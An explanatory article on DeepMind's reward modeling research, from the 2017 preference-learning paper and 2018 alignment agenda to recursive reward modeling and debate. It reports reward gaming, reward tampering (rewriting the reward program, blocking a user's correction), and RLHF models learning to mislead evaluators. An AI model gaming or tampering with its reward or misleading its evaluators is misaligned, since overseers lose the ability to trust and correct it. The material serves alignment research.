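# DeepMind's reward modeling research, from the 2018 agenda to Sparrow

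## What a learned reward is, and who was working on it

Reward modeling is a method for training an AI system toward a goal that people can recognise when they see it but cannot write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's behaviour and choose the ones they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the system is then trained to score higher on its predictions. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, built a research direction around the method for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. Over the next four years DeepMind staff tried it in games, in simulated worlds and finally in two language systems, GopherCite and Sparrow. When applied to language models, the method is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and most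 people have encountered it through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained that way.

### Tasks that come without a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number for how well things went, and changes so as to collect more of that number, the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains it with a thermostat. At each step the thermostat reads the room temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). It earns a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The rule that picks an action from the temperature is the policy. At first the policy flips the heater more or less at random, and after many trials it settles on heating the room when the room is cold. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

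$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards.

The reward $r$ is hard to specify for most useful work. An engineer can write a thermostat's reward in one line, and a video game supplies its own in the form of points. But as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, tasks such as answering emails or running a business come with no score, and the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the job done. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the simpler examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A reward function for cleaning the table would have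 to determine from the robot's sensor readings whether the table is clean. A rough version will often produce behaviour that scores well but leaves the table dirty, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

Conversation is harder still. A program can check an answer to "Who is the president of the United States?", but when Lambert also asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, both wrote passable ones that no formula can rank. Researchers have automatic measures for text, such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a machine's summary shares with a human one. But in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues cited earlier work in which training directly on such a measure could make the writing worse. They added that the goal of a dialogue is hard to define without the human participant.

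Christiano and colleagues explained why two obvious ways to train a system without a score fall short. People could demonstrate the behaviour for the system to copy, but some behaviour is hard for a person to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. A person could also watch the system and give rewards live, but reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too long for a person to supervise. A reward model reduces the human work because people judge a small sample of the behaviour and the network scores the rest. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

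### Fitting scores to comparisons

A preference comparison asks raters which output is better, so they don't need a rating scale. Ziegler and colleagues tried the more obvious method, scores out of ten, in an earlier version of their work and dropped it. Two good raters would use the scale differently, scores could cluster at 7 and 8, and raters changed their standards as the policy's output changed.

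The step from choices back to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. If the reward model gives two outputs the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two outputs have scores of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that the rater picks the first 73% of the time, because $e^2$ is about 7.39, $e^1$ is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

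Fitting uses the same formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each recorded comparison, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first output and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Training then adjusts the network's parameters so that the chosen output scores higher and the rejected one lower. The push on the scores is about 2.7 times as strong if the rater chose the second output, which the model considered less likely. Over many raters, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted rate matches the observed one. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the first output, the gap is about 1.

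This kind of reward therefore encodes how often raters would pick one thing over another, not how much better it is. A trivial improvement that every rater notices produces a larger difference in reward than a major one that half of them miss.

The network also has to score outputs that nobody has rated. For text, engineers usually start from a language model and, as Lambert describes, add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. Because the reward model starts with what the language model already encodes about language, it can learn from relatively few comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 to steer a model toward a cheerful or a descriptive style.

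People make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed in their formula a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Ziegler and colleagues, whose raters chose the best of four texts, measured how often raters agreed. Two raters picked the same summary of a Reddit post 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two of the paper's authors, who knew exactly what they were looking for, agreed 61% of the time.

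More data averages out noise in the ratings, but not a habit that raters share. In the same study, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The learned reward reflected these raters' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and they suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

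### Changing a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous body of writing, and the resulting model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany. Engineers can turn such a model into a useful assistant using several methods, which Google and DeepMind would combine differently.

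Prompting takes the fewest resources. The engineer puts text, such as instructions or a few sample exchanges, before the user's question, and the model continues from there. The model's parameters don't change.

In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on example answers that someone has to write or select. The objective is still next-token prediction, so the model learns to imitate these answers. The examples don't show it what to avoid, whereas comparisons also give information about a worse answer.

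Reranking uses the reward model without changing the language model. The system samples several answers, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. Lambert calls this best-of-N sampling. DeepMind's researchers write "@8" when they sample eight answers. This takes about eight times as much computation as sampling one, for every question. Reranking can only choose from answers the language model already produces.

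Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole reply counts as one action, which the reward model scores with a single number. During training, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The extra computation happens during training, so the trained model can answer by generating a single reply. Unlike reranking, reinforcement learning can also make common a kind of reply that the original model would almost never have given, which makes it both attractive and dangerous.

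The reward model learned from comparisons between ordinary outputs. Its scores mean little for text very different from those, and training will push the language model toward whatever odd text happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues showed this in a test where a classifier of product reviews replaced the human raters and rewarded positive continuations of passages from novels. With no constraint on how far its outputs could drift, the language model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

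Their remedy, since then standard, is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\rho$ the model before reinforcement learning and $\pi$ the model in training. A reply loses more points the more training has raised its probability. At $\beta=0.1$, the setting Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, a reply that has become ten times likelier loses 0.23 points, and one a thousand times likelier loses 0.69. The average of the logarithm over replies from $\pi$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so engineers call the deduction a KL penalty.

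Under this penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model has two possible replies, equally likely at first, with scores of 2 and 1. The best policy gives the first reply 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. When the penalty is this weak, a one-point difference is enough to make the policy almost always choose the higher-scoring reply, even if the difference is a mistake by the reward model.

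Researchers can also keep collecting comparisons on the policy's newest outputs and refitting the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues found that this seemed to help with summaries but made little difference for style.

The penalty keeps the text fluent but has no bearing on whether the reward favors the right text, as an accident at OpenAI showed. A coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, and the model still wrote natural language while training pushed it toward whatever raters liked least. The instructions had told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

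### DeepMind, Google and OpenAI

The idea of learning a reward from people's judgements predates this work. Lambert traces it to systems such as TAMER, in which people scored a program's actions one after another. Christiano and colleagues applied it to large neural networks and much harder tasks. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. DeepMind (2017), which had a dedicated technical AI safety team, presented their joint paper as the first result of a collaboration in that field, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) likewise credited "DeepMind's safety team". Leike and his DeepMind colleagues then set out a long-term programme for the method, while OpenAI's researchers turned to applying it to language models.

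Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* describes it as an independent unit that kept operating from Britain, one of the "other bets" of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google also had its own AI researchers in the United States, including the Brain team within Google Research, and the company's chatbots came from those researchers.

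*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) presented Meena, an early chatbot, on behalf of the Brain team. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Kulshreshtha, Adiwardana and colleagues, 2020) describes how Meena was trained only to predict the next token in public social media conversations. People then judged whether its replies were sensible and specific, and Meena scored 72%. These judgements evaluated Meena, whereas reward modeling would have also used them to train it. In 2020, DeepMind had a research programme for learning from human preferences, while Meena belonged to another part of Alphabet, across the Atlantic.

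The main dates run as follows.

- **June 2017.** OpenAI and DeepMind researchers publish their joint paper on learning from preference comparisons.
- **November 2018.** Leike and colleagues at DeepMind propose reward modeling as a research direction for alignment.
- **September 2019.** Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI apply a learned reward to a pretrained language model.
- **January 2020.** Google's Brain team presents Meena.
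- **March 2022.** OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and DeepMind's on GopherCite appear within weeks of each other.
- **September 2022.** DeepMind presents Sparrow.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which it trained with the same methods as InstructGPT apart from slight differences in data collection.
- **March 2023.** Google opens its chatbot Bard to the public.
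- **20 April 2023.** Google merges DeepMind and the Brain team into one unit under Hassabis, who announces it to staff in a note that Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day.

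## The argument of DeepMind's 2018 paper

In November 2018 Leike and colleagues argued that reward modeling, which had so far worked in video games and simple simulations, could scale up to align agents more capable than people. Their argument assumes that a machine can learn what a user intends, and that people can judge results more easily than they can produce them. Even if both assumptions hold, any of five practical problems could stop the method from scaling.

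### The problem and its division in two

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" frames the agent alignment problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" An agent is any system that acts step by step in an environment, such as a robot arm in a kitchen or a program using a web browser. Its policy can draw on all its past observations and actions. The user can also communicate with the agent, for example through demonstrations, scores or comparisons. A solution is a policy whose behaviour matches the user's intentions. Which policies qualify depends on the user as well as the environment, since two people with identical kitchens may want different dinners.

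Unexpected behaviour can be good or bad. Leike gave an example of each in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. OpenAI had trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for passing over buoys. Instead of finishing the race, the program collected points by circling in a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human would have chosen, and the move turned the game in its favour. Move 37 served the intended goal of winning at Go, while the boat's circling did not help it race. A method that prevented all unfamiliar behaviour would therefore have prevented Move 37 as well.

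The proposal therefore separates what to achieve, which the reward model learns, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns. Users judge outcomes and don't have to work out which earlier action caused them, a problem known as credit assignment. In TAMER, the person scoring each action had to solve that problem. The separation also lets engineers switch to a stronger learning algorithm when one appears and helps them diagnose failures, since they can check whether the reward model has the wrong goal or the policy is pursuing the right goal badly.

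Rohin Shah, who reviewed alignment research in the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that the separation was worthwhile. He agreed that a goal specification would probably be easier to inspect than behaviour, but called such advantages speculative and noted that rewards inferred by related methods often failed to generalise. He also disliked committing to a reward function, which people find unintuitive. He suspected that if agents could understand language, he would not want a system to translate his words into a reward and then maximise it. RLHF later combined the two approaches, using a numerical reward to train chatbots to respond well to users' instructions in ordinary language.

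Leike and colleagues wanted their method to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable method keeps working when agents outperform people. An economical method adds no cost and loses no performance, because otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned agents. A pragmatic method is a "minimal viable product", good enough for people to say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. That is a modest standard for a method meant to reach superhuman agents. They also noted that a more capable agent is more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour. A system could therefore be better aligned than its predecessor and still do more damage.

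### Can a machine learn what someone intends?

Assumption 1 is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Most people manage to learn what others want, and neural networks given enough labelled examples can learn concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Some intentions may have no crisp definition, in which case learning is the only option. The paper acknowledges that networks do poorly on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs altered to fool them, but treats these problems as relevant to the assumption rather than contradicting it.

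Much of the paper's argument depends on this assumption. Safety researchers had listed many ways an agent's incentives could go wrong: it might disable its off switch, cause irreversible side effects, cheat when nobody is watching, or create other agents to help it. Reward modeling was supposed to solve all of these problems at once, because people understand what is wrong with each of them and a reward model could in principle learn to penalise them.

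The comparison between reward modeling and classifying pictures of cats and dogs is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward anything the reward model overrates, while photographs aren't selected to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The labels also differ, since a person's approval of an answer is only indirect evidence that the answer is what they wanted.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured that second difference on question-answering and programming tasks. Models trained on an imperfect learned reward became better at persuading evaluators even when their output was wrong. The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a perfect one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the perfect reward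 did not encourage better explanations, and unconvinced evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. Even a reward model that predicted these evaluators' judgments perfectly would not have measured correctness.

Other evidence supports the assumption. Leike, by then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay of December 2022, that language models start out with detailed knowledge of human preferences and values. An agent trained from scratch in games would have to learn all of it. InstructGPT had needed only about 50,000 comparisons. The 2018 paper had suggested that an agent competent at broad real-world tasks might already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, so that a user would need less feedback to convey a goal. Such prior knowledge makes it easier to learn what raters prefer, but it doesn't bring their preferences closer to what they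 intend.

Leike said moral philosophy was a bad fit for the method. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he explained that he could judge whether a book on the subject was novel or interesting, but didn't know how he would judge whether it had changed his values in the right direction.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Assumption 2 is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Leike's usual example was a backflip, which he could recognise on video but not perform. "Easier" could mean requiring less labour, fewer insights or, more formally, less computation. If the assumption is true, people can train agents to do things that they can't do themselves.

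Leike and colleagues used complexity theory for the formal version. Suppose a traveller wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once, using only existing roads. There are about 60 million billion possible orders, and every known algorithm for finding one that works takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed trip only requires looking up 20 roads. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and most believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

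That belief implies that checking can be much easier than solving. It doesn't show how common this is among useful tasks, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers a general explanation: when a question has many correct answers, producing one is easy, but a checker has to handle the borderline cases. Having many correct answers doesn't always make checking hard, though, since there are infinitely many odd numbers and it is trivial to check whether a number is odd.

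The backflip is also a different sort of example from the round trip. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap between generating and verifying from an aesthetic gap, in which people recognise great prose that they couldn't write or explain. Aesthetic judgements are fallible. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that selecting outputs with an approximate judgement of quality raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is correct.

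The 2018 paper gives yes-or-no questions as an exception to its assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Saying "yes" takes no effort, but to judge whether "yes" is right, the user may have to work out the whole answer. The paper argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This works well for a mathematical proof, where a reader can check each step. In other cases, the argument assumes that explanations are easier to evaluate than to produce, which is what it was meant to establish for answers. The 2024 experiments are a problem for that assumption, because evaluators withheld approval from correct answers with poor explanations, and other models had learned to get their approval for wrong answers.

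Leike's later defence in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* used everyday examples, including sports, smartphones and academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours in total to review, yet separate committees reached the same verdict 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 63% of the time, so the reviewers did only modestly better than chance, though with about a hundredth of the effort that writing the paper took.

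The same essay lists exceptions. A signature is easier to write than to authenticate. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label promises, so the market fills with poor products. Leike was also unsure how much easier evaluating code is than writing it when running the code would be dangerous, and he expected work designed to deceive its reviewer to be much harder to judge. The last exception matters most for reward modeling because training can produce deceptive work without anyone intending it.

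More recent tests have used models as the judges. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), researchers had three models check their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had got right when solving. This supports the view that checking is easier than solving, but less strongly than it appears to. A checker that approved every step would match the solving rate exactly, and one that rejected every step would beat it if most of the steps were wrong.

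Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. Shah's example was an agent that teaches mathematics to children, where days or months pass before there is anything to evaluate. When an outcome is too complicated for a person to judge unaided, the paper's proposal is recursive reward modeling, in which previously trained agents help with the evaluation.

### A suitable reward exists, but someone has to find it

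Leike and colleagues gave a short proof that the right reward function exists. Let $H$ be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should and avoids the incentive problems above. Define a reward function that gives the agent a positive reward every few steps if its history so far belongs to $H$, and zero otherwise. As long as $H$ isn't empty, an agent that maximises this reward perfectly will stay in $H$. Strictly, the agent must also be able to stay there, because no reward can prevent bad luck from pushing a history out of $H$ if that can happen whatever the agent does.

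The proof shows that a reward can express good behaviour in principle, but it constructs that reward from $H$, which nobody can write down. Suppose a household robot makes 30 yes-or-no choices a day, which gives about 1.07 billion possible days. If its owner labels 10,000 of them as acceptable or unacceptable, more than a billion remain, and every possible way of labelling those is consistent with the owner's feedback. A simple lookup table would be enough if feedback were unlimited and came from the right situations, but with a realistic amount, the accuracy of the learned reward depends on how the network generalises to the unlabelled days.

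"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" lists the conditions that the proof does not establish. The reward model must have enough capacity to represent the function, learn it from a practical amount of data, and generalise correctly to new cases. The policy must then get close enough to the best behaviour under that reward.

### Five obstacles and the proposed remedies

**The amount of feedback.** Judging a novel means reading all of it, so an agent learning to write fantasy would get very few judgements. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" suggests splitting the feedback into levels, with comments on spelling and tone for each paragraph and comments on plot for the whole book. If the reward model estimated its own uncertainty, people could give feedback only where it would improve the model most. They could also annotate existing material. The paper estimates that annotating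 the roughly 500,000 hours of feature-length films in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million, at ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 an hour.

**The distribution of feedback.** A reward model has to score situations the agent has never been in, so that it can guide the agent toward good ones and away from bad ones. Common neural networks extend their predictions in straight lines far from the training data, so an extreme input could wrongly receive an enormous reward. Collecting feedback while the policy trains ("online") keeps the data close to what the policy currently does. Researchers could also choose a network with a better inductive bias (its built-in tendency to generalise in one way over another), or state goals in natural language, where very unfamiliar inputs may be rarer. The authors wrote that they knew of no principled solution.

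Everitt and Hutter, whose work the paper cites on reward hacking, related the problem to Goodhart's law in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into two problems with different remedies. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, as the boat did in its lagoon. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For instance, a bug in Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves, so an agent could theoretically use it to give itself a higher score.

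*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a small grid world, where an agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. Suppose the program that computes the reward mistakes shiny rocks for diamonds. Pushing shiny rocks into the goal area is gaming. Rewriting the program so that rocks earn points is tampering with the reward function, and feeding it false information about what is in the goal area is tampering with its input. Everitt and colleagues also count influencing the feedback that trains a reward model as tampering, so an agent could tamper by interfering with the user's own judgement.

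An agent that plans ahead can avoid one motive for tampering if it scores every imagined future with its present reward function. Suppose it considers rewriting the program and then delivering one diamond and three rocks. The rewritten program would give that future 4 points, but the present one gives it −2. Delivering only the diamond scores 1, so the agent does better by leaving the program alone. It could still gain by blocking a correction from its user, which is tampering too. The method doesn't prevent gaming either, because the present function already contains the mistake.

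The paper's remedy for gaming is a better reward model. Users can correct loopholes as the policy finds them, and researchers can train other agents to search for loopholes first, much as companies hire people to attack their own security. The paper called gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. It reprinted Atari results in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model scored ever higher on it while its real game score collapsed, but also cited successes in games and simulated movement as signs that the problem could be avoidable in practice.

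**Unacceptable outcomes.** A simulated agent can fail thousands of times without doing harm, but some real-world mistakes are unacceptable even once. An email assistant must never send certain messages, and a cooking robot must not try poisonous ingredients to find out what happens. Users could give feedback on hypothetical situations, perhaps described in words, much as people learn about dangers from stories. Engineers could also train a second model to block forbidden actions, though someone has to know which actions to forbid. A block is more reliable than a large penalty, since a penalty of 100 points won't deter an agent that expects to gain 150 later.

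Even with a correct reward model, training can produce the wrong behaviour. The paper calls this problem the reward-result gap and defines it as the difference between the reward model and the reward the policy appears to be maximising, inferred from its behaviour. For example, a cleaning robot that never opens the cellar door during training never discovers that cleaning the cellar earns points, so it acts as if only the upstairs mattered. The paper proposes searching for such failures with adversarial tests, and having the agent act cautiously or defer to a person when it is uncertain.

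They matched their ten remedies to the problems as follows.

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Online feedback, existing data, feedback at several levels, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Distribution of feedback | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | Online feedback, feedback on hypothetical situations, planning with a model of the environment, blocked actions, adversarial training |
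| Unacceptable outcomes | Feedback on hypothetical situations, planning with a model of the environment, blocked actions, adversarial training |
| Reward-result gap | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

These were directions to explore, and few had evidence behind them at the scale the paper discussed. Users would also need reasons to trust the resulting agent. One suggestion was to split the policy into a part that writes a readable plan and a part that carries it out, so that a person could approve the plan first. Another was to prove mathematically that an agent meets a specification, although the value of the proof would depend on how well any learned specification had been learned.

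### Why not learn from what people do?

Imitation is the obvious alternative to reward modeling, since an agent that copies well-behaved people should behave well. Leike and colleagues objected that it requires demonstrations from experts, while non-experts can often give feedback. They also argued that much expert thinking is not visible in the expert's actions, such as solving a problem by noticing that it resembles another. Their main objection was that even a perfect imitator is only as good as the person it copies, apart from gains in speed and consistency. They therefore expected imitation to fall behind, though they thought imitators might be useful as research assistants.

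Inverse reinforcement learning watches a person act and infers the reward that would explain their actions. Many rewards can explain the same actions, and a reward of zero for everything always fits because it makes every action equally good. Mistakes make the inference harder, since a chess player who loses may have blundered or may have wanted to let a child win. Acting is also an inefficient way to communicate. It is quicker to tell a robot that you want coffee at 8 a.m. every day than to make it at that time for several days while the robot watches. Reward modeling also needs an assumption about human error, and the 2017 work assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. But asking people directly what they prefer leaves much less to infer.

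Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a two-player game that treats communication as part of the problem. The user and the agent begin with the same prior, a set of probabilities over what the user might want. The user then learns their own reward function, and both players act to maximise it. For example, the user might reach for the coffee tin partly to show the agent what they would like. Leike and colleagues replied that people can't see their own reward functions, and that a person who could would just write theirs down for the agent. They added that designers can't dictate how users behave, which an optimal solution to the game would require. They also argued that the approach only replaces the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying a prior. This last criticism also applies to their own method,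 because a reward model's inductive bias determines how it scores cases that nobody has judged, which is much of what a prior does.

### What the paper left out, and the forum debate

The paper set aside what it called the preference payload: whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine those of different people, and when the agent should disobey. It considered only one agent and one user, and claimed that the method would work with any ethical or legal framework, given enough feedback. In the talk slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) called these questions important but again put them aside. In practice engineers can't postpone them for long, because fitting one reward model to the pooled choices of many raters already combines their preferences and gives the majority's choice the higher score. The paper also said that success was "not guaranteed" and that readers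 should not take it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, announced the paper in *New safety research agenda* (2018) on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, asked whether the paper's agenda was a subset of Paul Christiano's existing programme. Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure, and that his team had understood Christiano's central idea, iterated amplification, as something quite different, closer to imitating an expert's reasoning.

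Christiano explained that he meant iterated amplification as a general framework with two alternating steps. One makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and using the agent on each. The other trains a fast new agent to match the result. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fitted this description but that, as he understood it, DeepMind had "arrived at [it] mostly independently". Wei Dai remained unsure what was new, since an earlier post of Christiano's had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. The paper itself claimed less novelty than the word "new" in the forum title suggested. It described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification, and presented its contribution as a more detailed account of the challenges, the remedies and how they fit together.

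Wei Dai's other, more fundamental question was whether the proposal could rely on the user's judgement, since people judge reliably only in the sort of circumstances they are used to. A very capable agent might change a user's surroundings so much that the user's judgements stopped making sense. Leike agreed that this was "an obviously important problem" and said that DeepMind was thinking about it. He put it outside the paper's scope because he considered aligning one agent with one user the hardest technical part of alignment.

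Wei Dai didn't accept that the two could be separated. He asked readers to imagine an AI user whose partial utility function gives sensible values in a narrow range of situations and a mixture of "I don't know" and random numbers elsewhere. A helper that maximises those values may end up in situations where they are random. The helper is aligned by a simple definition, but many people would find that unacceptable. Dai suggested to Leike a more defensible position, that researchers could first solve the easier case of a reliable user as practice for the full problem, provided they said clearly what would remain unsolved.

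The objection applies directly to Assumption 1. The paper treats unfamiliar situations as a difficulty for the reward model, which more feedback or better generalisation might fix. If users have no settled intentions about such situations, the model has nothing to learn accurately, and asking users for more feedback would only collect more of the random numbers.

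## Using trained agents to help people judge harder tasks

People can't always judge a result without help, because it may be highly technical, like machine code, or have effects that take years to appear, like the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents that have already learned easier tasks help the user judge a more capable agent. Researchers have since tested parts of the idea on book summaries, code and mathematics. DeepMind now focuses on debate, a closely related method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge.

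### How one agent helps train the next

The user first trains agent $A_1$ by ordinary reward modeling, on a task simple enough to judge without help. At step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user judge what agent $A_k$ produces. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and $A_k$ learns to get high reward from that model. The helper might find background information, summarise large amounts of data, examine the new agent's internal workings or solve a smaller problem that the user hands over. The scheme assumes that helping to judge the new agent's task is easier than doing it, and this has to be true at every level.

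The paper's main example is the agent that writes fantasy novels. To spare the user from reading whole drafts, helpers could give a short report on each aspect of a draft. The paper names four kinds of help and says that reward modeling trains the helpers too. It doesn't specify the comparisons, but they could look like this:

| Helper's task | Comparisons that could train the helper |
|---|---|
| Summarise the plot | Raters read a short story and choose the more accurate of two summaries |
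| Check spelling and grammar | Raters choose the better of two lists of corrections to the same page |
| Summarise how the characters develop | Raters who know a story choose between two accounts of how its hero changes |
| Assess the flow of the prose | Raters read a passage and choose the fairer of two assessments |

Suppose the novelist agent produces two 400-page drafts. The user reads perhaps ten pages of reports on each draft and picks the better one. That choice becomes one training example for the novelist's reward model.

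The helpers' work also gets harder to check as the books get longer. A rater can check the plot summary of a ten-page story by reading the story, but doing the same for a 400-page novel takes the hours that the helper was meant to save. The plot summariser may therefore need its own helper to summarise single chapters, and so on until a person can judge each piece directly.

Leike and colleagues compared the arrangement to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, while the user instructs the chief executive. As more levels are added, the user does a smaller share of the judging and has to trust the agents with the rest.

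### Aspects that nobody checks

None of the four helpers would notice that a novel is dull, or that its plot comes from someone else's book, so users who see only the helpers' reports would score a dull novel with a tidy plot as highly as a gripping one. The paper warns that if the evaluation neglects an aspect of the task, training can push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if dull novels are easier to keep tidy, the agent will learn to write them.

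The proposed remedy is to train one agent to suggest how to split up the evaluation and another to criticise the suggestion by naming aspects it omits. The user could also judge a split by its real-world results, such as whether readers finish the books, but the user needs helpers partly because such results are slow to arrive.

DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) said that the difficulty with recursive reward modeling is choosing the simpler subproblems. It also pointed out that an AI system may act on statistical patterns that can't be described briefly in words. A helper could then judge a novel correctly but be unable to tell the user why.

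### The analogy with logic

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) supports the scheme with an analogy from complexity theory, taken from *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes a behaviour $x$ and the user decides whether to accept it. If $\varphi(x)$ means that the user accepts $x$, the agent's job resembles proving $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$, "there is an $x$ that the user accepts". When the user can check $x$ quickly, as when adding up the length of a round trip through 20 towns, the task has the structure of an NP problem.

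Now add a helper. Agent $A_2$ proposes a plan $x$, agent $A_1$ names its worst weakness $y$, and the user decides whether the plan survives the objection. $A_2$ wins if it does and $A_1$ wins if it doesn't. A perfect critic finds a fatal objection whenever there is one, so a plan that survives its best objection would survive all of them. The pair of agents is therefore working on a harder kind of statement:

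$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

This means that there is a plan that survives every objection. Another level adds another quantifier, giving $\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z$, which means that there is a plan for which every objection has a good reply. With 1,000 each of possible plans, objections and replies, there are a billion combinations, but the user has to judge only the one that the agents present.

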